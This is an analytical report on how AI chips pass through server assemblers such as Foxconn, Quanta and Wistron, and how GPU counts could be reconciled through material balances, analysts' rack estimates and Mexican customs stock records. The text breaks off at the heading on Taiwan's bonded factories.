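# Server manufacturers as the weakest stage in AI chip reconciliation

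## How AI chips become servers and how counts are reconciled

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of NVIDIA, a Californian company that designs chips and pays other firms to make them. Before a GPU can be used, server assemblers have to mount it on a board, fit the board into a server with memory, networking and cooling, and often install the server in a rack with others. These assemblers sit in the supply chain between a few chip plants and a great many data centres.

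Governments that restrict exports of accelerators, and researchers who would like to monitor the largest AI training runs, want to know how many accelerators exist and whether any have gone missing. They can find out through reconciliation, a bookkeeping method in which each firm in the supply chain reports how many accelerators it received, shipped and still has. An auditor then compares the figures of neighbouring firms and explains every difference. Server assemblers handle nearly every data-centre accelerator, so the method depends heavily on their figures.

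### From packaged chip to rack

NVIDIA owns no chip plants. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that plants cut into individual chips. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and uses CoWoS, a TSMC packaging technique that sets processor silicon and memory stacks side by side on a shared base. This step produces a packaged chip, the smallest object that anyone would call a finished GPU. The packaging firm holds the chip for NVIDIA.

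The package is then mounted on a circuit board, which makes it a module or, in some products, a plug-in card. NVIDIA also hires contractors for this kind of work, and names Hon Hai Precision (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as assembling, testing and packaging its final products. The board carries the serial number that people usually mean when they talk about tracking chips. NVIDIA's guide to finding this number (2023) points to a bar-code sticker on every GPU, so a warehouse clerk can scan the number even if the part has never had power.

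In servers of the H100 and H200 generation, eight modules go onto one baseboard, which NVIDIA sells under the name HGX. NVIDIA notes that NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, could join at most eight GPUs into one group until the rack-sized systems came out. The baseboard has its own serial number field. A sample readout from NVIDIA also has a field for the chassis, the box around the baseboard, but it is blank, presumably because another company makes the chassis. The server assembler supplies the chassis, ordinary processors, power supplies and fans, and puts its own serial number on the finished server.

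The rack-sized systems are built from compute trays instead of eight-GPU boxes. A compute tray is a flat server, which in the GB200 model holds two central processors and four GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Eighteen compute trays and nine NVLink switch trays make up a rack that NVIDIA calls the NVL72, and Lenovo Press lists the same layout for the later GB300. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture* lists two boards per compute tray, which puts two GPUs on each board.

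Lenovo's support page *GPU problems* shows a March 2026 readout from a GB300 rack that identifies both a GPU and the rack holding it. The GPU's serial number is 1652725032738, and the chassis, which here means the whole rack, has the serial number 1822725187334. The readout lists the GPU in slot 26 and tray 16. Both are correct because slot numbers include the switch trays and tray numbers leave them out, as NVIDIA explains in the manual for its monitoring software. The switch trays can also report the chassis serial number, according to NVIDIA's manual for them. Anyone with access to a running rack can therefore use software to match each GPU to its rack.

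Counting serial numbers can undercount GPUs, because the serial number that NVIDIA's software reports belongs to the board, and some boards carry more than one GPU. Each GPU has its own identifier, the UUID, but it matches no physical label. A clerk at a loading dock can scan the serial number on the sticker but can't see the UUID, while an engineer can read both once the machine is switched on. NVIDIA warns that some servers lack the management controller that would report serial numbers remotely, and some controllers can't list them.

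Ownership is much harder to follow along this path than possession. An assembler that buys modules from NVIDIA owns them until it sells the server. A contractor that builds boards for NVIDIA, or racks from parts that a cloud company has already bought, may hold thousands of GPUs that never appear in its accounts as its own inventory. The inventory figure such a firm reports may therefore depend on whether it comes from the accounts or from a warehouse count.

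### The firms in the middle

Server manufacturers fall into three groups, and the differences matter for counting. A contract manufacturer builds to someone else's design. An original design manufacturer (ODM), such as Quanta, designs servers as well as building them, and its customers use them or sell them under their own names. A branded maker, such as Lenovo or Supermicro, puts its own name on the machine and deals with the buyer. Supermicro sells its version of the NVL72 rack as a "SuperCluster" (Supermicro datasheet, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster*, 2025). It also designs and assembles much of its own hardware, which is probably why people class it as an ODM. But it has its own sales force and customer list, so it should know things about buyers that a pure ODM may never learn.

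Distributors and other resellers buy servers and sell them on, sometimes to another reseller, and build little or nothing themselves. One company can have several roles. Wistron, for example, builds boards as NVIDIA's contractor and servers as an ODM, so a single figure for "GPUs handled by Wistron" would mix two kinds of business.

In the *Business* section of its annual filing, NVIDIA lists whole racks, subsystems and modules as the usual forms in which it delivers its products. It counts branded server makers, original design manufacturers (ODMs), system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. Many of the organisations that end up running the hardware buy it from those firms rather than from NVIDIA.

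That leaves NVIDIA at some distance from the end user. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for fiscal year 2026, NVIDIA estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of the data-centre revenue it booked from customers headquartered in Taiwan. An auditor would want a list of end customers rather than an estimate. But the figure is meant for investors and covers revenue, not units, and NVIDIA may well hold better records than it publishes.

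### What counts as one

Two ledgers must use the same unit to be comparable. A typical AI server holds 8 GPUs, and an NVL72 rack holds 72, in 18 trays of 4. But each Blackwell GPU, the kind in GB200 and GB300 racks, is a package containing two large pieces of processor silicon, called dies, so the same rack also holds 144 GPU dies. If a chip plant counts dies and an assembler counts packages, their totals will differ by a factor of two even when both count correctly.

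NVIDIA itself has switched between counting packages and counting dies in its product names. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that at the company's conference in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised on stage and announced that the next generation would be named by the number of dies. The next rack, with 72 packages as before, would be called Vera Rubin NVL144. In January 2026 NVIDIA was using "NVL72" again, and Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, wrote that the proper name had become unclear. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) reports that NVIDIA apparently dropped the die count because it would have been too large a break with the older names.

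NVIDIA now lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors for the Vera Rubin NVL72, so one package is one GPU again. This matters in practice because NVIDIA (2026) announced with its August results that Vera Rubin was in full production. A buyer who recorded a 2025 order for ten "NVL144" racks as 1,440 GPUs will count 720 on delivery, even though none are missing.

Racks are also an unreliable unit for counting chips. SemiAnalysis lists a variant of the GB200 system, the NVL36x2, that spreads 72 GPUs over two racks. The journalist Luke James reports in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* that the POD, a complete cluster, has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin GPUs. At 72 to a rack, the GPUs fill only 16 of those racks. The other 24 hold central processors, storage, network switches and Groq 3 LPUs, which are chips that speed up running trained models. A count of GPUs leaves out the LPUs, although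 they are accelerators in the ordinary sense and each LPU rack holds 256 of them.

Analysts interested in total computing power use another unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100 chips that would supply the same amount. This helps in comparing companies or countries, but nobody can count H100-equivalents in a warehouse. The package is the natural unit for reconciliation because it stays whole from the packaging line to the data centre.

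Even when firms count GPUs by package, adding their reports together can count the same GPUs twice. If one company builds compute trays and ships them to another that installs them in racks, both can truthfully report shipping 72 GPUs per rack. A regulator who adds the two reports would then count 144 GPUs for a rack that holds 72.

### The material balance

The arithmetic comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check that uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use. The starting point in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a manual of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a boundary around some area where staff can determine every transfer in and out and can take stock of what is inside. Ordinary movements within the boundary need no report. For a given period, opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the book inventory, which is what ought to be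 there. Staff then count what is there. The formula, as in the glossary entry DOE's *Material Unaccounted for* from the United States Department of Energy, amounts to this:

unaccounted difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Take a server assembler over one quarter. It starts with 4,000 GPUs and receives 80,000. It ships 9,500 eight-GPU servers, or 76,000 GPUs. The books therefore call for 8,000 at the end, and the stocktake finds 7,900:

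(4,000 + 80,000 − 76,000) − 7,900 = 100

A hundred GPUs are unaccounted for. In a plant that processes loose nuclear material, DOE expects a nonzero remainder because measurements are uncertain and processing is messy. For countable items such as GPUs, the remainder should be zero, and anything else is a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate. The IAEA cautions, though, that a remainder is an estimate of how much could have been diverted, not in itself evidence that anything was.

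The gap in this example is 100 modules, which isn't a multiple of eight, so missing eight-module servers can't explain all of it. Some of the gap is probably loose modules, such as faulty ones returned to NVIDIA, spares sent to a customer, or a few scrapped on the production line or borrowed by the test lab. If the plant has records of those movements, the auditor enters them and the gap shrinks, ideally to zero.

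Part of the gap may also have arisen before the goods reached the plant. A shipper-receiver difference is the gap between what one party says it sent and what the next party finds. Under IAEA rules, the receiver first records the sender's figure, then enters an adjustment on the day it establishes the discrepancy. Suppose NVIDIA invoices 80,000 GPUs and the assembler scans 79,960. Once the assembler records the missing 40 as a shipper-receiver difference, they no longer count toward its own unexplained remainder, which falls from 100 to 60, and the auditor can take them up with NVIDIA and the haulier.

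If 100 NVL72 racks replace 900 of the servers, the plant still ships 76,000 GPUs, because 100 × 72 and 900 × 8 both equal 7,200. The figures the auditor sees depend on how the clerk enters each rack.

| Each rack entered as | GPUs booked as shipped | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|
| 72 (packages) | 76,000 | 100 |
| 1 (rack) | 68,900 | 7,200 |
| 18 (trays) | 70,600 | 5,500 |
| 144 (dies) | 83,200 | −7,100 |

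Only the top line is correct. If the clerk counts a rack as one unit, 7,100 GPUs appear to be missing when they are in a customer's data centre. If the clerk counts dies, there are 7,100 more GPUs in stock than the records account for, enough to hide a theft of several thousand. These mistakes tend to be easy to spot because the false part of the gap is an exact multiple of the number of racks.

Timing differences also cause discrepancies. In the earlier example of 9,500 servers, suppose that 500 of them, holding 4,000 GPUs, leave on the evening of 31 March but the clerk books the shipment on 2 April. The stocktake on 31 March correctly finds 7,900 GPUs, but the books show only 72,000 shipped, so the remainder rises from 100 to 4,100. The late entry then adds 4,000 GPUs to the next quarter's shipments, although they were not in that quarter's opening stock, and makes that quarter's remainder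 4,000 too low. Over the two quarters, the error cancels and the original 100 remains. Goods in transit at the end of a quarter produce the same pattern between two firms whose books are both in order, because the sender counts them in March and the receiver in April.

To avoid counting items in the wrong period, the IAEA rules set a hard cut-off. A period ends at midnight on the day of the stocktake, and any change on that day counts as having happened before the stocktake. Chip firms have no common cut-off date. NVIDIA's fiscal year ends in late January, so its quarters close about four weeks after the calendar quarters that many other companies use. NVIDIA also tells investors that the supply of finished goods may bunch near the end of a quarter, when a two-day slip moves the most units into the wrong period.

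A gap is probably a timing error if it reverses in the next period, and probably not if it stays or grows. But a firm with something to hide could get around this test by recording a new "late" shipment every quarter to explain the same gap, which would never fully reverse. An auditor who suspects this has to ask for the transport papers from the last days of the period as well as the ledger.

### The claim about server assembly

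The case for governing AI through hardware relies on how few firms make the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. They list chip design, the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and fabrication as steps that a few firms dominate, but they do not list server assembly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the class that efficient AI chips use. Monitors could therefore establish total output by watching the production lines.

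Shavit expects tracking chips to get harder after fabrication, because more facilities can cut wafers and package the chips. This is probably less of a problem for the leading accelerators, since NVIDIA's depend on the specialised CoWoS packaging process. In Shavit's scheme, each holder is responsible for any chips that go missing while it has them, until they reach their final owner. A directory then links each chip's identifier to that owner. The scheme has no separate role for the server assembler.

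The claim under test is that server assemblers' counts should be the hardest in the chain to trust, because many firms in many countries assemble the servers, while a few plants fabricate and package the chips.

The claim is plausible, but its conclusion depends on more than the number of firms. More firms do mean more ledgers, more ways of deciding what counts as one unit, and more chances that some firm keeps poor records, but they don't determine how good any one firm's count is. A bar-coded part that costs tens of thousands of dollars is about as easy to track as stock gets, and a company that loses a hundred of them has every reason to look for them. The trade may also be less scattered than the claim assumes. NVIDIA reports that two direct customers brought in 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. It doesn't name them, so one or both could be distributors, and revenue is not a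 unit count. Still, a good share of the volume evidently goes through a few very large accounts, and the rest through many smaller ones.

The kind of mistake also matters. If a plant ships 76,000 GPUs but reports 75,900, a stocktake and a material balance should catch the wrong count.

The count can also be right when the units are wrong. If someone replaces 100 new GPUs in the store with 100 dead ones, the stocktake still finds 7,900 and the balance doesn't change. To catch the swap, an auditor has to compare serial numbers with NVIDIA's list. Someone could also move a serial number sticker from one board to another, so the auditor would be wise to switch on a sample of machines and read the electronic identifiers too.

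Diversion, the movement of chips to a holder or place other than the declared one, often leaves an assembler's unit count correct. For example, a plant might report and ship 9,500 servers, all with valid serial numbers, but send 200 of them to a buyer who passes them on to somebody else. A stocktake at the factory can't detect this. Detecting it requires records from the receiving end or a visit to the data centre where the servers should be.

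## Rack production at Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron

The companies that assemble NVIDIA's rack-sized systems should be the server manufacturers best able to give reliable unit counts, because the machines are large and very expensive, and three Taiwanese manufacturers build most of them. KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical* (2026), a broker's report from July, names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as the main assemblers and puts their combined share at 80 to 90% of demand.

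These racks also have few buyers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) estimates that five North American cloud companies bought about 70% of them in 2025. TrendForce expects the five companies' share to fall to 60% in 2026 as Tesla, CoreWeave and others buy more.

### Who builds the racks, and where

Morgan Stanley analysts estimate each maker's monthly output. *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) puts the April total at about 8,300 Blackwell racks, or about 600,000 GPUs at 72 per rack.

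| Maker | Racks, April 2026 | GPUs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Foxconn | 3,700 | 266,000 | 45% |
| Quanta | 2,100 | 151,000 | 25% |
| Wistron | 1,300–1,400 | 94,000–101,000 | 16% |
| All others | 1,100–1,200 | 79,000–86,000 | 14% |

The last line is the remainder of the total. It includes Wiwynn, a server maker affiliated with Wistron, and presumably Inventec, which NVIDIA lists among the builders of its newer Vera Rubin systems. Foxconn's own claim is close to the estimate in the table. In late 2025, Foxconn put its share of the AI server market at 40% and expected more in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Supplier Foxconn Posts Record Q3 Profit as AI Fuels Growth* (2025), though that market includes more than NVIDIA's racks.

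Wiwynn matters more for chips from companies other than NVIDIA. KGI says it is the main assembler of AMD's coming Helios racks, mostly for Meta, and expects it to gain from orders for racks of Amazon's Trainium chips. KGI forecasts 40,000 to 50,000 Trainium3 racks in 2026 and expects shipments of Google's TPU v8 racks, some of which Foxconn and Quanta build, to rise above 70,000. These racks hold different numbers of chips from NVIDIA's, so the totals aren't comparable, but counting only NVIDIA racks would leave out a large part of the accelerators that go through these factories.

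The companies that build the racks are easier to identify than the buildings they use. Foxconn has more than 240 sites in 24 countries, and many of those sites have nothing to do with servers, according to an August company statement carried by I-Connect007 (2026). The company plans to spend more in Taiwan, Mexico, Vietnam and the United States, including Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026) reports that the factories Foxconn is building in Mexico and Texas will make AI servers for NVIDIA.

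The Texas plant is also due to start mass production of Vera Rubin systems in shipping-container form in early 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃* (2026). A clerk there could then record a whole container as one unit, the same mistake a careless clerk might make with a rack.

Quanta also builds servers in the United States, and Wiwynn in Mexico and Malaysia, but outsiders cannot easily tell which of these plants handle NVIDIA racks or how many racks each one ships. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the whole Vera Rubin supply chain. That figure appears to include suppliers of all kinds of parts, so it is little help in estimating how many factories install GPUs. An auditor would first need a list of the plants that do, because a material balance covers one site at a time.

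### Levels of assembly

Server makers number the stages of assembly, though usage varies a little. Work on circuit boards comes below level 10, or L10, which usually means a complete and tested server. In a rack-sized system, that is one compute tray. L11 is a full rack with its trays, switches, power supplies and cooling installed and tested together. L12 is a group of racks connected and tested as a cluster, often at the data centre.

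One company may make the boards, trays and racks, or several may share the work. Boards and trays are compact and easy to ship. A finished rack weighs more than a tonne and needs a lot of power and liquid cooling for testing, so there is good reason to assemble it near the customer. A rack could therefore start as boards in Taiwan, become trays in Mexico and be assembled in Texas. The same 72 GPUs would then cross two borders and appear in three plants' books. If one company owns all three plants, it has to remove the transfers between them before it reports a total.

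Kao and colleagues calculate Wistron's figure in the table above by counting its compute trays and converting them into racks, so 1,350 racks means about 24,300 trays. They warn that deliveries to end customers are probably lower than their totals, because the trays still have to go through rack assembly and testing. That difference is one of timing, but there could also be double counting if some of the trays go to another company whose racks are in the same table. The published total doesn't show whether any do.

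### Does NVIDIA now supply finished trays?

In 2025 J.P. Morgan analysts reported that, starting with the Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA would ship complete L10 trays with processors, GPUs and cooling already installed, instead of letting server makers and cloud companies design their own boards and cooling. Tom's Hardware covered the report in *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* and called the information unofficial. When an analyst asked about this on Wistron's earnings call that November, Wistron replied that it continued to handle the work and that the change would have no major impact, according to TrendForce (2025).

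By May 2026, more evidence had emerged that few companies make the trays. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), an unsigned summary of research by SemiAnalysis, reports that only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron could run automated assembly of Rubin trays on their own. Most other manufacturers could do rack integration, which is Wiwynn's main business. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Wistron said. It is less certain whether NVIDIA itself sells all the finished trays. The number of makers may also grow, since Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* reported in March that NVIDIA wanted more suppliers.

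If tray production is really concentrated in three companies, counting GPUs is much easier. NVIDIA names 29 partners in production of Vera Rubin, of which about 20 make servers and the rest mostly sell storage or software. An auditor would have to read about 20 sets of books to count the GPUs at all of these server makers, but could count the same GPUs earlier, at the three companies' tray lines. Each company may have tray lines in several plants, so the auditor might have to visit more than three sites.

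The rack builders would receive trays of four GPUs, so they should have hardly any loose modules to account for, apart from repairs. If NVIDIA also owns the trays until it sells them, its ledger would cover one more stage of the supply chain, and auditors could check it against the tray makers' books. The auditors would still need the rack builders' records to learn which customer received which tray.

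### What a plant writes down

Normally, a clerk checks an arriving pallet of GPU boards against the supplier's packing list and scans the serial numbers into stock. Workers who build a tray scan each board and then the tray's own label, so that the factory's software links the boards to the tray. A test station switches the tray on, reads the electronic identifiers and logs them with the results. When the rack leaves, the software produces a shipping list of the trays and boards inside it. Plants that import parts duty-free must also account for them to customs.

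All of that is an inference from how electronics plants generally work. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron very likely do something similar, since they could hardly handle repairs and warranties otherwise, but none of them is known to publish an error rate for its serial-number records or an outside audit of them. Foxconn reports that it has automated nearly 100% of its surface-mount work, the step in which machines solder components onto boards. That doesn't show that its records are accurate, because someone can still forget to update the database after a repair.

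The racks themselves give better reasons to expect accurate counts. NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack, so a full test should reveal an empty slot or a dead module. The Lenovo readout from a running GB300 rack also shows that software can match a GPU's serial number to its rack, so a plant could check every shipping list against the hardware before shipment. Whether the plants do this for every rack isn't public.

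An assembler would also lose more than it earns from building a Vera Rubin rack if it had to pay for three lost GPUs. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the GPUs make up about 51% of the rack's cost, or about $55,000 each. The assembler adds only about $149,600 of value to the whole rack.

Errors are probably most common at the repair bench. Suppose a tray fails its test and a technician replaces a board but forgets to scan the swap. The plant's total stays correct, because one board went out and one stayed behind. But the shipping list includes the faulty board, which is still in the building, and the stock list includes the good one, which is on its way to a customer. Counting the boards would miss this error, but scanning the shelves would find a serial number recorded as shipped. Nobody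 outside the plants knows how often this happens.

### Estimating units from monthly revenue

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish monthly revenue. An outsider without access to shipping lists might try to estimate the number of racks from these figures.

Quanta's revenue is a good check on the estimate of 2,100 racks. Kao and colleagues put its April 2026 revenue at NT$340 billion. According to S&P Global (2026), servers bring in about 84% of Quanta's revenue, and AI systems bring in about 80% of server revenue. If April was typical, AI systems brought in about NT$228 billion. Divided by 2,100 racks, that is NT$109 million per rack, or about $3.4 million at NT$32 to the dollar. Wallstreetcn prices a GB300 rack at just under $4 million, so the result is in the right range.

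Revenue is much less useful for counting racks. An outsider who started from the revenue and assumed $4 million a rack would get about 1,800 racks, 300 fewer than Morgan Stanley's estimate. The gap amounts to more than 20,000 GPUs at one company in one month. This comparison also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because analysts probably use the revenue figures when they estimate racks, and because Quanta's AI systems include Google's servers as well as NVIDIA's.

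Monthly changes in revenue are also hard to interpret. Quanta's revenue fell 6% from March to April, but Kao and colleagues attribute this mainly to notebook computers, whose shipments fell 34%. They think rack shipments barely changed. iPhones similarly affect Foxconn's revenue. In August, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) reported that custom-chip servers and ordinary servers were supporting Taiwanese makers' revenue while they waited for Vera Rubin to reach volume production. Revenue can therefore hold steady while shipments of NVIDIA racks fall.

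Prices are also changing quickly. S&P Global projects that Quanta's server shipments will grow about 20%, from 3.04 million units in 2025 to 3.64 million in 2026, while the average price rises 75%, so server revenue would roughly double. TrendForce expects shipments of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks to grow by more than 50% in 2027 and their total value by 214%, largely because a Vera Rubin rack costs about twice as much as a GB300 rack. An estimate that assumed shipments grew as fast as revenue would count about twice as many racks as TrendForce expects.

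The companies publish unit figures only as growth rates. In May Foxconn forecast "high double-digit growth" in AI rack shipments for the second quarter (I-Connect007, 2026). Three days earlier Kao and colleagues had estimated an increase of 18% over the first quarter, to about 10,000 racks. Both may be right, since Foxconn didn't say which earlier period it was comparing with. Its AI racks also include racks with custom chips, not just NVIDIA's. Smaller makers can be just as vague. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 2026 Vera Rubin Rack Ramp Without a Volume Target* (2026) reports that ASUS announced higher shipments but gave neither a number nor the names of its customers.

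### Consignment

Under the older buy-and-resell arrangement, the assembler buys the GPUs and sells the finished rack at a price that includes them. Under consignment, the customer buys the GPUs and sends them to the plant. The assembler does the same work in both cases, but under consignment it charges only for that work and any parts it supplied, so its revenue excludes the price of the GPUs.

According to Wallstreetcn, Foxconn was the first of the big assemblers to raise consignment with investors, when it discussed its results for the last quarter of 2025. Quanta later said that it expected some projects to move to consignment in the second half of 2026. Neither has made clear what share of its racks this will cover. GMT8 Press reports that the change had already held back Foxconn's revenue somewhat by the first quarter of 2026. A milder version affects memory chips. *AI Data Center Infrastructure*,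 an unsigned industry report, says that Wiwynn is excluding part of its memory purchases from its revenue starting in 2026.

With a full price P, an assembly fee F and a share c of racks on consignment, the number of racks is

racks = revenue ÷ [(1 − c) × P + c × F]

As a hypothetical example with round numbers, suppose a manufacturer has revenue of $12 billion and receives $3 million for a rack sold at full price but only a $0.3 million fee for a rack on consignment. Without consignment, that revenue corresponds to 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. If half the racks are on consignment, average revenue per rack is $1.65 million, and the same $12 billion corresponds to about 7,300 racks, or 524,000 GPUs.

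| Share of racks on consignment | Average revenue per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $3.00 million | 4,000 | 288,000 |
| A quarter | $2.33 million | 5,200 | 372,000 |
| Half | $1.65 million | 7,300 | 524,000 |
| Three quarters | $0.98 million | 12,300 | 886,000 |

An outsider who doesn't know the consigned share can't tell these cases apart. Realistic prices make this harder, because P is also changing. At $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack and a fee of $149,600 for a consigned one, the same $12 billion could come from 1,540 racks with no consignment or 3,020 with half of them consigned.

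Foxconn's revenue totals for the third quarter of 2026 are weak evidence of how many AI racks it shipped. Revenue rose 46% on the year to NT$3.02 trillion, and cloud and networking products made up 54% of it, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Forecasts High Double-Digit Growth in 2027 AI Rack Shipments* (2026). The American Bazaar reported a share of 42% a year earlier, so revenue from these products grew by nearly 90%. Foxconn had forecast that its AI rack shipments would more than double over the full year, and prices were rising too. Consignment could explain why revenue grew more slowly than shipments, but so could slower sales of ordinary servers and network equipment, which are in the same total.

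Consignment may well help an auditor with access to the plant, even though it hides units from investors. The customer owns the GPUs and will want all of them back in racks, so it has reason to keep its own list of what it sent. The auditor can compare this list with the assembler's. Under buy-and-resell, the customer may have no record of the GPUs until the finished rack arrives. A reporting rule would have to cover all the GPUs the assembler held, whoever owned them.

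### How far the analysts' estimates differ

Analysts use information from suppliers as well as revenue. For 2026, KGI forecasts 65,000 to 70,000 NVIDIA racks and Morgan Stanley forecasts 70,000 to 80,000. The forecasts seem to differ by more than these totals show, because KGI's includes 5,000 to 10,000 Vera Rubin racks and Morgan Stanley's appears to cover only the Blackwell racks (GB200 and GB300). Without Vera Rubin, KGI's forecast is 55,000 to 65,000 racks, and the midpoints are 15,000 racks apart, or more than a million GPUs.

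The forecasts also change. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its range for 2026 from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000. Yet at the April rate of 8,300 a month, makers would produce nearly 100,000 Blackwell racks in a year. The forecast must therefore include slower months, presumably as the factories switch to Vera Rubin. That switch has also been delayed. In November, after KGI had made its forecast, Lee and Li's *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth as Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that the new systems were in short supply in the fourth quarter.

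KGI's rack estimates differ between the English and Chinese versions of its report. The English version gives 65,000 to 70,000 racks for 2026 and 60,000 to 70,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2027. The Chinese version, *訓練與代理型 AI 需求強勁將帶動電源、散熱、光通升級* (2026), swaps the two ranges, probably because of a translation error. This changes the low end of the 2026 range by 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs.

Analysts disagree about how many racks shipped in 2025, even in estimates made after the year ended. KGI puts the number at 25,000. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley expected 27,300, and the following May it raised its estimate to about 29,000. That is about 4,000 more racks than KGI's figure, or 288,000 more GPUs. Part of the difference may come from counting Wistron's trays as racks before anyone had built the racks. The plants' shipping lists could show how much, because they should record when each tray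 left and where it went.

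## Customs stock accounts in Mexico, Taiwan and the United States

A plant's shipping lists are private, but customs law also requires many plants to keep stock records. A government may let a factory, known as a bonded plant, import parts without paying duty if it accounts for all of them. Each part must leave the country inside a product, go to scrap, or have its duty paid when it enters the home market. Mexico, Taiwan and the United States, where assemblers build many of the racks, all have such schemes. If the assemblers use these schemes for GPU boards, they already keep records of accelerators for a government.

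### Mexico's IMMEX programme

IMMEX is Mexico's programme for factories that import goods temporarily, work on them and export the result. Each factory needs stock-control software that meets Annex 24 of the foreign trade rules. The finance ministry, Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público, lists what the software must record in *Anexo 24 de las Reglas Generales de Comercio Exterior para 2025* (2025). According to IDC Online's *Anexos RGCE 2026* (2026), the ministry replaced all the annexes in January 2026, and Annex 24 still covers the same subject. The details below are from the 2025 text.

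In the basic version, Part A, the factory records the number, type and date of each import declaration. It lists its materials and products by tariff line (the customs category that sets the duty), commercial description and unit of measure. For each period, it also records how many imported components it used and how many products it made from them. When products leave, the software subtracts their components first in, first out, starting with the oldest import declaration that still has components to subtract and then moving to the next oldest.

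Missing GPUs could easily go unnoticed under Part A, because the balance report it requires gives totals only by tariff line. Memory modules can fall under the same line as GPU boards, and a server plant imports far more modules than boards.

Part B, which applies to certain certified companies, is much closer to what an auditor of accelerators would want. The company's business software must send the part number, quantity, value, supplier and invoice of every receipt to a separate stock-control system within 24 hours. For shipments, it also sends the customer's identification number and the sales order. The company runs the stock-control system but must give customs online access to it. Staff can't edit the figures it receives, except for dollar values on transfers that exist only on paper. The system also records shortages, surpluses and scrap, and compares the factory's own stock figures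 with the customs balance, which effectively makes it a material balance.

Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Primera modificación al Anexo 24 de las Reglas Generales de Comercio Exterior* (2024) added a Part C for certified companies in October 2024. These companies keep the records described in Part A, but must update them within 48 hours of customs clearance. They must also give the tax authority's foreign trade auditors a username and password, so the auditors can read the account without visiting the plant.

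Mexico's customs law generally requires imported parts to leave the country within 18 months. Annex 24 sets no permitted rate of loss. A factory can clear scrap from its account by exporting, donating or destroying it, and must explain any other loss. Penalties are set in the customs law, not the annex. A February 2026 reform made internal control procedures compulsory and tightened the factory's duty to send the customs authorities data that match its electronic file, according to IMCP's *Noticias Fiscales 2026-35* (2026).

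### Twenty missing baseboards

Suppose a Mexican plant imports 10,000 eight-GPU baseboards in three months and builds them into servers, one board per server. It exports 9,940 servers. The software discharges the boards in order of arrival.

| Import declaration | Boards imported | Discharged by exports | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| February | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
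| March | 2,500 | 2,440 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,940 | 60 |

Nothing in the table looks wrong, since a working plant always has some boards waiting. The gap appears only when someone counts the boards in the store and finds 40 instead of 60. The plant then has to explain 20 missing boards, or 160 GPUs. It might show that it returned 12 faulty boards to NVIDIA, destroyed 5 under a customs declaration, and never received 2 that were on the supplier's invoice. That would leave one board, or 8 GPUs, unaccounted for.

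The account would not reliably show when the boards went missing. Even if somebody stole all 20 in January, first-in, first-out accounting would leave them on the March declaration. If the plant then imports another 3,000 boards in April and exports 3,000 servers, the exports clear the 60 boards left from March and 2,940 of April's, so the open balance is again 60, all from April. As long as the plant keeps importing this model, the missing boards appear to be recent imports and never reach the 18-month limit. The limit would expose them only after the plant switched to another model and the last balance aged, while a stocktake would find them much sooner.

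Counting by value is worse, because a small valuation error can hide missing boards. Annex 24 lets certified electronics makers discharge the value of their imports under each tariff line instead of the quantity. Suppose each board costs $200,000 and a plant imports $2 billion of boards. Its exports discharge $1.988 billion, leaving $12 million open. The 40 boards in the store are worth $8 million, so $4 million, or 20 boards, is missing. But if the plant values the boards in its exports at $201,000, an error of half a percent, only about $2.1 million stays open, and the store seems to hold nearly $6 million too much.

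Even a perfect count by part number would miss swapped boards and diverted servers, just as a plain unit count does. With serial numbers, the plant could identify the 20 missing boards, and NVIDIA could watch for them in repair and warranty requests.

### Taiwan's bonded factories

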